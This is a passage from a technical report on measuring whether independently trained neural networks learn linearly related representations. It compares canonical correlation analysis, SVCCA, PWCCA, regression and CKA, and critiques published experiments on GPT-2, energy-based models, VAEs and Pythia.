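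Fitting the directions on one set of inputs and scoring them on another avoids this inflation. The researcher computes the m pairs of directions from the fitting set, applies them unchanged to the embeddings of new inputs, and averages the m correlations found there. For unrelated models, this average is close to 0 at any width, because directions that matched by chance on the fitting set are unlikely to match on new inputs. For an exact affine relation, it is still 1, provided that the fitting set determines the map. When the models are only partly related, errors in the fitted directions push the held-out score below the true value, while the fitting score lies above it. A large gap between the two scores is a sign that the sample is too small.

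Regularization helps when some directions have almost no variance and their estimated correlations are unstable. Ridge CCA adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to EEᵀ/n and E′E′ᵀ/n before inverting them. This damps the weak directions, but it also removes the invariance that made CCA suitable. For example, if f′ has two independent coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and A is diagonal with entries 1/3 and 3, then f = A f′ has variances 1 and 9. The relation is exactly linear, yet with λ = 1 both regularized correlations equal 3/√(2 × 10), about 0.67. It is safer to use the ridge only to choose the directions, and then compute ordinary correlations along them on held-out inputs, which in this example equal 1.

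### Directions that carry little variance

Roeder and colleagues point out that most of the variation in a deep network's representation tends to lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which leaves many dimensions of noise. CCA gives each noise dimension the same weight as a dominant direction, and more data does not fix this.

Suppose two 768-dimensional representations agree perfectly in 100 dimensions, which carry nearly all the variance, and contain independent noise in the other 668. The true mean canonical correlation is 100/768, or 0.13, which understates how much of the variation the models share. With 5,000 inputs, chance correlations in the noise raise the estimate to about 0.41, so most of the estimate is an artifact.

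Singular value CCA (SVCCA) removes low-variance directions before running CCA. It applies principal component analysis to each representation and keeps the leading components that together explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99 percent. Roeder and colleagues compared GPT-2 models using a version that keeps a fixed number of components, from 16 to 768.

Dropping low-variance components makes the score depend on scale, so SVCCA can give 0 for a linearly equivalent pair. In the example with variances 9 and 1, the leading component of f′ is its first coordinate and that of f is its second. Each explains 90 percent of its model's variance. CCA on the full embeddings gives 1, but SVCCA with one component compares two independent coordinates and gives 0. A 99 percent threshold would keep both components here and give 1, but it would give 0 if the variances were 999 and 1 and a suitable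 A exchanged them. The models in each of these pairs make identical predictions if the unembeddings change by the inverse transpose of A.

Such extreme exchanges may be rare between networks that differ only in their random seed, since separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions have the most variance. Even so, a low SVCCA score is evidence against linear equivalence only if the full embeddings also score poorly, and a high score shows agreement only in the dimensions that SVCCA keeps.

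The number of components matters even when the models agree on scale. In *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support*, Song, Schreier and colleagues (2016) simulated two sets of 20 variables with 30 samples. The sets shared three signals, with true correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each also had two stronger signals of its own. Five components gave estimates close to the truth. Using fewer removed some of the shared signals and made the estimates too low, while using more made them too high. Song and colleagues proved that adding components never lowers any of the estimated correlations, although the mean can still fall because each extra component adds another, usually weaker, correlation. Choosing the number is difficult because principal component analysis picks the directions with the most variance within one data set, and these need not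 be the ones that the two sets share.

For models in the theorem's family, we can avoid the dependence on scale by truncating the centered logits UᵀE instead. The rank check already uses these logits, and they are the same for linearly equivalent models. We take the singular value decomposition of UᵀE for each model, keep the leading r right singular vectors (each a pattern of n values, one per input), and apply CCA to the two sets. These vectors are linear combinations of the rows of E, so they still describe the embedding, but they are ordered by how much each direction contributes to the logits. A linearly equivalent pair scores 1 for every r, unless the r-th and (r+1)-th singular values are equal. Because the leading patterns are the ones that dominate the logits, this method is closer to comparing the models' predictions.

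### Weighting instead of cutting

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain mean of the canonical correlations with a weighted one. In Klabunde and colleagues' definition, a correlation gets more weight the more its canonical variable (the inputs' positions along that direction) overlaps with one model's original coordinates. The overlap is the sum of the absolute inner products between the canonical variable and each row of E, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

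PWCCA passes the test that SVCCA fails, because if every canonical correlation is 1, so is any weighted mean of them. But PWCCA depends on scale again when the match is imperfect. If the variances stay as in the example but the second coordinates of the two models correlate at only 0.2, the mean canonical correlation is 0.6. With canonical variables of length 1 and weights from f′, whose coordinates have standard deviations 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and PWCCA is 0.8. Swapping the order of the two models takes the weights from f instead, which makes them 0.25 and 0.75 and halves PWCCA to 0.4.

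Published PWCCA scores may not all use the same weights. Gröger and colleagues weight each canonical correlation by the sum of the absolute values of its canonical variable over the inputs, and attribute this choice to the original implementation. If all the canonical variables have the same variance, this weight reflects the shape of a variable's distribution rather than its share of the representation. PWCCA also approaches its maximum on independent data once the width reaches the number of inputs, so it needs a baseline as much as the unweighted mean does.

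### Regression error and single-coordinate matching

Fitting the map directly, instead of using canonical correlations, also reduces the influence of noise. Least squares on a fitting set gives the matrix B and shift b that best predict f(x) from f′(x). The held-out score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of f, both computed on new inputs.

On the fitting set, R² is also a mean of the squared canonical correlations, each weighted by the share of f's variance that its canonical variable explains. Regression therefore measures how much of one model's variance a linear map can recover from the other, while CCA measures how many of its dimensions the map can recover. Two models can have an R² of 0.99 and still disagree completely in hundreds of low-variance dimensions, some of which may matter for the predictions. R² also depends on which model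 is being predicted, so it is best reported in both directions.

The mean correlation coefficient is a stricter measure from research on generative models. It correlates every coordinate of f with every coordinate of f′, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total absolute correlation, and averages the correlations in that pairing. Willetts and Paige (2021) explain the underlying distinction in *I Don't Need u*. Weak identifiability means that two training runs give representations related by an invertible affine map. Strong identifiability also requires the map's matrix to be essentially a permutation, so that single coordinates correspond.

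The theorem for this report's model family establishes only weak identifiability, so a low mean correlation coefficient does not count against it. For instance, if two 768-dimensional representations have uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and differ by a random rotation, their mean canonical correlation is 1 but their mean correlation coefficient is about 0.1. A high mean correlation coefficient would go beyond what the theorem implies and would need another explanation.

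The table below lists the scores for the two-dimensional example, in which f′ has variances 9 and 1 and f has variances 1 and 9.

| Score | Exactly linear relation | Second coordinates correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0.6 |
| SVCCA, one component | 0 | 0 |
| PWCCA, weights from f′ | 1 | 0.8 |
| PWCCA, weights from f | 1 | 0.4 |
| R², predicting f′ from f | 1 | 0.904 |
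| R², predicting f from f′ | 1 | 0.136 |
| Mean correlation coefficient | 1 | 0.6 |

The mean correlation coefficient does well here only because A is diagonal and keeps the coordinates separate.

### Testing embeddings and unembeddings together

All of these scores use only the embeddings, so they don't test the half of the theorem about unembeddings. Running CCA again on the unembeddings does not fix this, because each run can fit a different matrix. The earlier hybrid of Model 2's embeddings and Model 1's unembeddings could therefore pass both runs.

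The second run also has a fixed sample size, because its samples are labels instead of inputs. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has 512 dimensions and 1,000 labels. Two unrelated unembeddings of that size have 2 × 512 − 999 = 25 canonical correlations equal to 1 and a mean squared correlation of 0.51.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that close logits do guarantee a high score on each run. Let D be the average squared length of the difference between the two models' centered logit vectors, and let μ be the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's centered logits, which is the variance of its weakest logit direction. Then the mean canonical correlation is at least

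1 − D/(mμ),

for the embeddings and for the unembeddings. One very weak direction makes μ tiny and the guarantee empty. And even when the bound is useful for both runs, it doesn't control how far the two matrices are from being inverse transposes of each other.

A joint test has to fit a single matrix on either of the two halves and then apply that matrix to both.

**From the unembeddings.** Let U and U′ hold the centered unembeddings of the two models as columns. A language model has far too many choices of labels for the averaging that Nielsen and colleagues proposed, but least squares can use all the labels at once:

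A = (UUᵀ)⁻¹ U U′ᵀ.

If the models are linearly equivalent, this matrix is the A of the theorem. It was computed without any embeddings, so any input can be used to test whether f(x) = A f′(x). The hybrid and Model 1 have equal unembeddings, so A is the identity. On input a, however, their embeddings differ by (1, 2) − (0.5, 4) = (0.5, −2), so the test detects the mismatch that CCA missed.

The length of f(x) − A f′(x) depends on the units of f, so it is better to multiply the difference by Uᵀ and express it in logits. The least-squares fit then splits the total disagreement into two parts. Leaving out any bias, and averaging over inputs,

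mean ‖Uᵀf(x) − U′ᵀf′(x)‖² = mean ‖Uᵀ(f(x) − A f′(x))‖² + mean ‖(U′ᵀ − UᵀA) f′(x)‖².

The left side is D. On the right, one term comes from A's error in matching the embeddings and the other from its error in matching the unembeddings. The cross term vanishes because least-squares residuals are orthogonal to the fit. The identity also implies that two models with nearly equal logits always pass the test when errors are measured in logits, so passing adds little to a direct comparison of predictions. Errors measured in the units of f can still be large in directions where the unembeddings barely differ.

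The alternative is to fit A by regression on the embeddings of a fitting set, then check whether g′(y) − g′(y₀) = Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) for the labels. This form of the theorem's second half avoids inverting A, which may be badly conditioned. The fit doesn't use the unembeddings, so their agreement is separate evidence that one matrix links the embeddings and the unembeddings. For the hybrid, regression finds the matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 0.5, which predicts unembedding differences of (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), but the actual differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

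In a language model, thousands of the labels are rare tokens, and training may determine their unembeddings poorly. Weighting each label by its frequency would keep these tokens from dominating the result. One can also apply the fitted map to held-out embeddings of the second model, pass the mapped embeddings through the first model's final layer, and compute the KL divergence from the second model's predictions. This weights each mismatch by its effect on the probabilities.

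## What canonical correlation has shown between retrained models

The first experiments appeared with the theorem. Roeder and colleagues started with an artificial task built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, then moved on to image patches and finally GPT-2. At each step they had less control over whether the models met those assumptions.

### A synthetic task built to fit the theorem

Each input in the artificial task combines a point in the plane, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 3, with 20 coordinates of random noise that make the task harder. The label is whichever of 18 angular sectors around the origin contains the point. The embedding has two dimensions, so the diversity condition needs only three labels.

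Two models can be expected to make equal predictions only if both can represent the true distribution. To meet this condition, Roeder and colleagues fitted one network to the sectors, then used its predictions as labels to train two more networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. Both could match the true distribution exactly if the labels were sampled from the first network's probabilities. If each input instead got its most likely label, no softmax could match the labels exactly, but two well-trained networks could still come close.

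The mean canonical correlation between the two networks rose during training and reached its maximum after about 4,000 steps. After the best linear map was applied, a plot of one network's first coordinate against the other's gave a nearly straight line.

Chance cannot explain this correlation, because two unrelated two-dimensional representations have a mean squared correlation of only 2/(n − 1). The shared input may explain some of it, since the informative part of the input is also two-dimensional, and two networks that merely passed it through linearly would match. But the correlation rose during training, so the inputs and the architecture don't account for all of it. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the relation the theorem describes, at least for one pair of networks in two dimensions.

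### Training time, data and width

The second experiment used contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10. The visible patch came from the top half of an image and its companion from the bottom half. The distractors came from the other images in a batch of 256, which gave far more candidates than the 65 needed for a 64-dimensional embedding. Both f and g were networks of three layers with 256 units each, and Roeder and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss stopped improving.

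The mean canonical correlation between independently trained models rose over the course of training. It was also higher for models trained on more data and for wider networks, with widths ranging from 64 to 8,192 hidden units and the embedding fixed at 64 dimensions. The error bars come from five pairs of models. The conference version describes the two-dimensional models as approximately linear transformations of each other, but reports only a strong trend in higher dimensions.

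The theorem predicts these trends indirectly. More training, data and capacity should bring each model's predictions closer to the true distribution, and so closer to the other model's. But the experiment did not relate similarity to the difference in predictions, so the link between the two is an assumption. Wider networks might also become more alike for reasons unrelated to the softmax. The assumption matters because Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar embeddings.

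Chance correlation is less of a concern. Roeder and colleagues fitted and scored the canonical directions on the same inputs, which inflates every correlation. But if the number of inputs is fixed, the inflation is about the same for all the models, so it can't produce a trend.

### How close to 1 are the GPT-2 models?

The largest models in the study were the four public versions of GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600 dimensions. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and recorded the vectors just before the final linear layer and at three earlier layers. They applied SVCCA to all six pairs of models, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components, and averaged the correlations over the pairs.

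The last layers were more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. The 2020 version of the paper concludes only this. The conference version adds that the models "approach a mean correlation coefficient of 1.0" and calls this strong evidence of linear identifiability. (The coefficient in question is the mean canonical correlation, not the stricter score that matches single coordinates.)

A value near 1 would mean the models share a great deal, because sampling alone would produce much lower scores. If the sentences averaged 25 tokens, analyzing all tokens together would use about 50,000 embeddings, and unrelated models would score about 0.1 with 768 components. Analyzing each token position separately, with 2,000 embeddings each, would raise that score only to about 0.55.

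The similarity between the GPT-2 models is harder to connect to the theorem because they differ in width and depth, not only in seed, and the larger ones predict text better. Two models of different widths that both meet the diversity condition cannot make exactly equal predictions, and no invertible matrix maps 768 dimensions to 1,600. Nielsen and colleagues give a bound on canonical correlations that allows different widths, but it requires the logit distance between the models to be small, and the GPT-2 experiment did not report that distance.

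The truncation weakens the evidence further. With 16 components, a score near 1 means that the 16 highest-variance directions of one model are almost linear functions of the other's top 16. The score doesn't measure the remaining 752 dimensions of the smallest model or the 1,584 of the largest. Even with 768 components, SVCCA discards more than half of the largest model's dimensions. Strong evidence would be a correlation near 1 between the full embeddings of two models with the same width.

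The comparison between layers is useful as a control because the theorem covers only the last layer, but it doesn't show that the last layers agree well. Correlations of 0.6 for the last layer and 0.4 for earlier ones would give the same ordering as 0.98 and 0.7. The ordering may also arise because the four models have different depths (12, 24, 36 and 48 layers). An intermediate layer of one model therefore has no exact counterpart in another, whereas the last layer supplies the logits in all four. Repeating the comparison with seed pairs would remove this problem, because their layers correspond one to one.

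### Energy models with and without labels

A better control is a model that the theory does not cover but that is otherwise trained in the same way. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, used one in their experiments on energy-based models. These models assign each input a number, its energy, and give inputs with lower energy a higher probability. In the conditional version, the energy of an image x given a class label y is f(x)·g(y), so

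p(x | y) = exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y),

where Z(y) makes the probabilities of all images integrate to 1. A classifier predicts the label from the image, while this model gives the distribution of images for each label.

The identifiability proof is almost the same as for a classifier. The log-ratio for two labels is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) plus a term that depends on Z but not on x. So if two models have equal distributions, their embeddings differ by a linear map and a constant shift, which canonical correlation ignores. The proof again requires m + 1 labels with linearly independent unembedding differences. Khemakhem and colleagues also assume that f is differentiable and that its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, has full rank.

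The control is an unconditional model, which replaces g(y) with a fixed vector of ones, so its energy is the sum of the coordinates of f(x). Adding any function of x to the first coordinate and subtracting it from the second leaves every probability unchanged, so the predictions barely constrain the individual coordinates.

Khemakhem and colleagues trained conditional and unconditional models from 20 random initializations on each of the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used CCA to fit a linear map on half of the test images and measured the correlations on the other half. The conditional models were more similar across initializations than the unconditional ones, both with the linear map and with only a reordering of coordinates. Khemakhem and colleagues conclude that the results validate their theory.

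The theory does not cover these conditional models either. Their embeddings had as many dimensions as the images, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The theorem requires at least one more label than the embedding has dimensions, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only 10 labels each, and CIFAR-100 has 100. Equal distributions would therefore fix only nine dimensions of the embedding for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 99 for CIFAR-100.

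The score also covers only part of the embedding. According to Willetts and Paige, who copied the procedure, Khemakhem and colleagues aligned the models in a space of 20 dimensions. For CIFAR-100, all 20 could lie within the part that the theorem constrains, but for the other two datasets at least 11 must lie outside it. High agreement in those dimensions would have to come from something else, such as the architecture or the training method.

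The map is also hard to fit for the CIFAR models, because half of the test set is only 5,000 images. If the 3,072-dimensional embeddings have full rank, at least 2 × 3,072 − 4,999 = 1,145 canonical correlations on those images equal 1 even if the models are unrelated. CCA then has no good way to find the 20 directions that really match. Scoring on new images prevents a falsely high result but can't correct a poor choice of directions, so the true agreement may be higher than the score for both kinds of model.

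Conditioning the model on labels made its features more reproducible, even with fewer labels than the theorem requires. It made the features more useful with one network but not with another. Khemakhem and colleagues trained models on eight classes of CIFAR-10 and used the features to tell apart the two remaining classes. With a small convolutional network, accuracy was 64 percent for the conditional model and 52 percent for the unconditional one. With the larger network from the CIFAR-10 consistency test, both reached about 80 percent.

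### Models that agree without a theorem

Willetts and Paige used a stronger control and found a much smaller difference. They studied variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short vector of latent variables and reconstruct the image from it. They compared three kinds:

- The identifiable VAE (iVAE) receives the class label, and its assumed distribution of latent variables depends on that label. An identifiability theorem covers it if there are enough labels.
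- VaDE receives no labels and learns to group the latent vectors into clusters by itself.
- The ordinary VAE has neither labels nor clusters.

They trained each kind of model with ten seeds in 24 settings. The settings combined three architectures, three image datasets and latent vectors of 50, 90 or 200 dimensions, except that one architecture was not used on MNIST. For the linear comparison, they followed the ICE-BeeM procedure with 20 canonical directions. VaDE models trained from different seeds agreed with each other more closely than iVAE models did when the networks were fully connected, and about as closely when the networks were convolutional or residual.

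They tabulated the stricter mean correlation coefficient, which matches individual coordinates. Averaging their values over the eight combinations of architecture and dataset gives the following.

| Latent dimensions | iVAE | VaDE | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 90 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The number of latent dimensions matters far more than the kind of model. The iVAE and VaDE did not differ significantly in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the models setting by setting (p = 0.422). The ordinary VAE scored lower than the iVAE (p = 0.029) and VaDE (p = 0.039), but neither difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.017. Willetts and Paige consider the difference too small to matter in practice.

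The absolute values may be too high. Ten runs make 45 different pairs, but Willetts and Paige count 55, which is the total if each run is also paired with itself. Those self-pairs always score 1, so if the averages include them, removing them would lower the iVAE's overall average from 0.61 to about 0.53. All three kinds of model would be affected in the same way, so the comparison between them would still hold.

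As in the ICE-BeeM experiments, even the supposedly identifiable model had too few labels to meet the iVAE theorem's conditions. For the Gaussian distributions in this study, the theorem requires 2m + 1 labels for m latent dimensions, so ten classes can cover at most four dimensions. Willetts and Paige point this out and infer that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for reproducible representations. That seems right, and it also means that reproducible representations are poor evidence for the theorem, since models that don't meet its conditions produce them too.

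The control probably did much better here than in the ICE-BeeM experiments because a VAE has to reconstruct the whole image from its latent variables, while an unconditional energy model uses only the sum of its features. Reconstruction constrains the representation even without labels. A control that lacks any such constraint is easy to outperform, and outperforming it does not show which constraint is responsible for the improvement.

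### Alignment error in a Pythia seed pair

Nelson and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a language model that does belong to the theorem's family. They reported the average alignment error between two models trained from different random seeds, rather than canonical correlations. They again expressed this error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors.

The comparison allowed four kinds of map between models. A signed permutation reorders the coordinates and may flip their signs. A rigid map also allows rotations and one overall scale factor. A linear map can be any matrix. The fourth method, independent component analysis (ICA), chooses new axes for each model separately to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible, then matches the coordinates between models.

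| Pair | Signed permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The two models in one of the masked autoencoder pairs differ in size. The theorem covers the whole ResNet-18 embedding only if the classifier has more than 512 classes.

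Nelson and colleagues write that GPT-class models show "excellent" linear alignment, as the theorem predicts. Whether the error of 0.131 is small depends on how far a typical vector lies from the mean. If that distance is 0.6 on the same scale, the linear map explains about 95 percent of the variance. If it is 0.2, because a few extreme vectors stretch the scale, the map explains only about 57 percent. A map that sent every vector to the mean would have been a useful baseline.

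The error sets an upper limit on R², the share of variance that the map explains. The variance of a set of vectors is half their mean squared pairwise distance, so on this scale the variance cannot exceed 0.5. The mean squared error is at least 0.131², or about 0.017, so R² is at most 1 − 0.017/0.5, or about 0.97.

The permutation error allows a rough estimate as well. Suppose that both representations are centered and have the same total variance s², and let ρ be the average correlation between matched coordinates, weighted by variance. The squared permutation error is then about 2s²(1 − ρ), and the squared linear error is about s²(1 − R²). Dividing one by the other removes s² and the awkward scale:

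R² ≈ 1 − 2(1 − ρ) × (linear error / permutation error)².

The value of ρ is unknown, so the table gives the result for two possibilities.

| Pair | Reduction in error from permutation to linear | R² if ρ = 0 | R² if ρ = 0.5 | Upper limit on R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 40% | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 82% | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 78% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
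| ResNet-18 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

These estimates are approximate because they treat the average error as the root mean squared error. Still, the Pythia pair comes out worst at any shared value of ρ. Its R² would reach 0.9 only if ρ were about 0.86, which would mean that individual coordinates already nearly coincided between the two seeds. That could happen if a few matched coordinates carried most of the variance, but then the high R² would mainly describe those few.

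Nelson and colleagues also measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the maps, which favors the linear map because it has the most free parameters. Overfitting alone would lower the squared error of a least-squares fit in 768 dimensions by about 15 percent with 5,000 embeddings, but by less than 1 percent with 100,000.

The word "excellent" is therefore too strong. The numbers support a substantial linear relation between the two Pythia models, but a large part could remain unexplained. This does not contradict the theorem, since two models of this size surely differ in their predictions. But without a measure of that difference, we cannot tell whether 0.131 is better or worse than expected.

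The gap between the rigid and linear columns is more surprising. Allowing any linear map instead of a rigid one reduces the error by only 13 percent for the Pythia pair, compared with 67 and 54 percent for the masked autoencoders. One might expect the reverse, because the theorem allows any invertible linear map for language models, while a separate result by Nelson and colleagues predicts a nearly rigid relation for masked autoencoders. A rotation with one scale factor captures most of the agreement that a linear map finds between the Pythia models. The theorem permits such a close match in scale but does not predict it, so training itself is the more likely cause.

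ICA helps test whether single coordinates have a stable meaning. It chooses each model's axes without using the other model. In the Pythia pair, it achieved 25 percent of the best rigid map's improvement over the permutation, leaving most of the rotation between the language models unresolved. The corresponding figures were 59 and 38 percent for the masked autoencoders and 40 percent for ResNet-18.

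### Newer comparisons of language models

Several studies from 2026 compare independently trained language models, but they don't measure whether the models' final embeddings are linearly related. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models from three seeds on 10 billion tokens each and used CKA to measure how similar the layers within each model are to one another. The resulting patterns were almost identical across seeds, with correlations above 0.99. But two models could share such a pattern without sharing any embeddings, for instance if each layer in both models only slightly changes the output of the one before.

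*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses more seeds, with ten runs for each of three training objectives, and compares all 45 pairs of runs within each objective. For each pair, it correlates the two models' tables of dissimilarities between inputs. This tests whether the models place the same inputs far apart, which linearly equivalent models need not do.

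*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Picozzi compared ten models from different families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For each model, Picozzi ranked pairs of text contexts by the distance between their last-layer vectors, and separately by the distance between their predicted distributions. Agreement across models was 0.61 for the vector rankings and 0.88 for the prediction rankings. A linear map need not preserve distances, so the lower figure is not evidence against a linear relation. The models also differ in more than their random seed, and their predictions differ considerably.

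*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the design the theorem needs. For each pair of models, it measures the average distance between their centered logits and how similar each input token's influence on the output is in the two models. Pairs with closer logits were more similar both in this influence and in how much attention the tokens receive. Repeating the analysis with held-out canonical correlations between final embeddings would supply the step missing from the experiments of Roeder and colleagues. The PolyPythias runs would provide the seed pairs, and their saved checkpoints would make it possible to test whether the embeddings become more similar as the logits do.

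## Why CKA tests a different claim

Many comparisons of retrained networks use CKA instead of canonical correlations. But CKA can be close to 0 for two models that are exactly linearly equivalent, and close to 1 for two models that agree in only one direction out of a hundred. This is because CKA depends on the variance along each direction, which the theorem does not constrain.

### The formula and its invariance

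As before, the columns of E and E′ are the centered embeddings of the n inputs. The covariance matrices of the two models are S = EEᵀ/n and S′ = E′E′ᵀ/n. The cross-covariance matrix C = EE′ᵀ/n holds the covariance of every coordinate of one model with every coordinate of the other. Let ‖·‖ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Then

CKA = ‖C‖² / (‖S‖ ‖S′‖).

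*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) derives this covariance form from the usual definition. The name "kernel alignment" comes from an equivalent form that uses kernel matrices. The n × n kernel matrix EᵀE holds the inner product of every pair of inputs in the first model, and E′ᵀE′ does the same for the second. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives ‖EE′ᵀ‖². CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices, each read as one long vector. The covariance form is more practical for language models because it needs only m × m matrices, however many tokens there are.

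If we replace f′ with cRf′, where R is orthogonal and c is a positive number, C becomes cCRᵀ and S′ becomes c²RS′Rᵀ. Orthogonal matrices do not change Frobenius norms, and the factor c² cancels, so CKA stays the same. A general matrix does change it. If f = Af′, then C = AS′ and S = AS′Aᵀ, so

CKA = ‖AS′‖² / (‖AS′Aᵀ‖ ‖S′‖).

In the earlier example, where f′ has variances 9 and 1 and A exchanges them, linear CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22, although the mean canonical correlation is 1. With variances M and 1, linear CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which tends to 0 as M grows.

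### Two pairs of models with opposite scores

Both of the following examples have m = 100 and use exact covariances, so sampling error plays no part.

**A linearly equivalent pair.** Let f be whitened, meaning that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Let f′ equal f except that its first coordinate is 100 times as large. If the second model's unembeddings have a first coordinate 100 times smaller, the two models make identical predictions. All the canonical correlations are 1. But S is the identity, S′ is diagonal with entries 10,000, 1, …, 1, and C is diagonal with entries 100, 1, …, 1. Therefore

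CKA = (10,000 + 99) / (√100 × √(100,000,000 + 99)) ≈ 0.10.

A smaller stretch also has a large effect. A factor of 10 gives a CKA of 0.20, and a factor of 5 gives 0.46.

**A pair that shares one direction.** Now let both models have one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1. The high-variance direction is the same in both, and the other 99 are uncorrelated across the models. The only nonzero entry of C is 100, so

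CKA = 10,000 / (10,000 + 99) ≈ 0.99.

Only one of the hundred canonical correlations is 1 and the rest are 0, so their mean is 0.01. If both models satisfy the diversity condition, they cannot make the same predictions, because no matrix maps one set of embeddings to the other.

| Score | Linearly equivalent pair | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0.01 |
| R² of the best linear map | 1 | 0.50 |
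| CKA | 0.10 | 0.99 |

When one of two linearly equivalent models is whitened, CKA has a simple form. Let λ₁, …, λₘ be the eigenvalues of the other model's covariance matrix, which are the variances of its principal components. Their participation ratio is

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

which is m if all the variances are equal and close to 1 if one of them dominates. Then CKA = √(d/m). In the first example d is 1.02, which gives 0.10 again.

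In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues multiplied synthetic 1,000-dimensional representations by random invertible matrices with Gaussian entries. CKA fell to 0 even when the mean and standard deviation of the entries were small. The mean probably matters most. By the formula above, a Gaussian matrix with mean 0 would give whitened embeddings a CKA of about 0.71 whatever its standard deviation. A mean as large as the standard deviation would create one dominant direction and reduce CKA to about 0.06.

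### Whitening turns CKA into a canonical correlation score

If we whiten both models before computing CKA, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation. Whitening replaces E and E′ with the matrices Q and Q′ from the CCA procedure, whose rows are orthonormal. Since QQᵀ and Q′Q′ᵀ are both the m × m identity, with norm √m, the formula becomes

CKA(Q, Q′) = ‖QQ′ᵀ‖² / m.

The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, and the singular values of QQ′ᵀ are the canonical correlations. Kornblith and colleagues also give the identity for models of different widths, where the denominator is the square root of the product of the widths.

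The two scores therefore differ only in how they weight directions. Let uᵢ be the pattern of values that the inputs take along the i-th principal component of the first model, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be that component's variance. Define u′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ in the same way for the second model. Then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / m,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² × Σλ′ⱼ²).

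Kornblith and colleagues show that ridge CCA, suitably normalized, moves continuously from the mean squared canonical correlation when the ridge is zero toward CKA as the ridge grows. This explains why adding a ridge makes CCA depend on scale.

### The case for measuring scale

Kornblith and colleagues point out that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse does not change the network's output. They still reject similarity scores that are invariant to every invertible linear map, because such scores are uninformative once the layer's width reaches the number of inputs and because training depends on scale.

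Even in a linear model, gradient descent first fits the input directions with the largest variance. Stretching the inputs changes this process, but rotating them does not. When Kornblith and colleagues plotted CIFAR-10 images on the first two principal components of the same layer in two retrained networks, the plots looked alike. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these large components, and the success of image-processing methods that use such distances shows that they carry useful information. A score that is invariant to all invertible linear maps would be the same for a pair of networks that matched only in their largest components as for a pair that matched only in their smallest.

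To compare scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted a success if the two were at the same depth.

| Score | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
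| SVCCA | 9.9% |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |

With nine layers, guessing would succeed about 11 percent of the time, so the mean canonical correlation did much worse than chance. The small-sample inflation of CCA probably explains this. If each image position counts separately, the first layers have 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 coordinates. With 50,000 training images, even two unrelated layers of that width would have a mean squared correlation of about 0.33. The inflation grows with the width of the wider layer, so the best match for a narrow layer may often be a wide one.

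A second experiment supports this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test, using 75,804 tokens, on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, whose layers all have the same width. They took representations at four points within each sublayer. Matching by mean canonical correlation now identified the right sublayer in 85 to 95 percent of cases, and matching by CKA did so in 74 to 96 percent. CCA did better at three of the four points. So the poor result on convolutional networks is not evidence against linear invariance when the layers have equal widths and there are enough inputs.

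After a step that rescales each coordinate, CKA showed that attention sublayers in the Transformers resembled one another more than they resembled feed-forward sublayers, and this pattern recurred across seeds. CCA cannot reveal the pattern because its scores are exactly the same before and after the rescaling.

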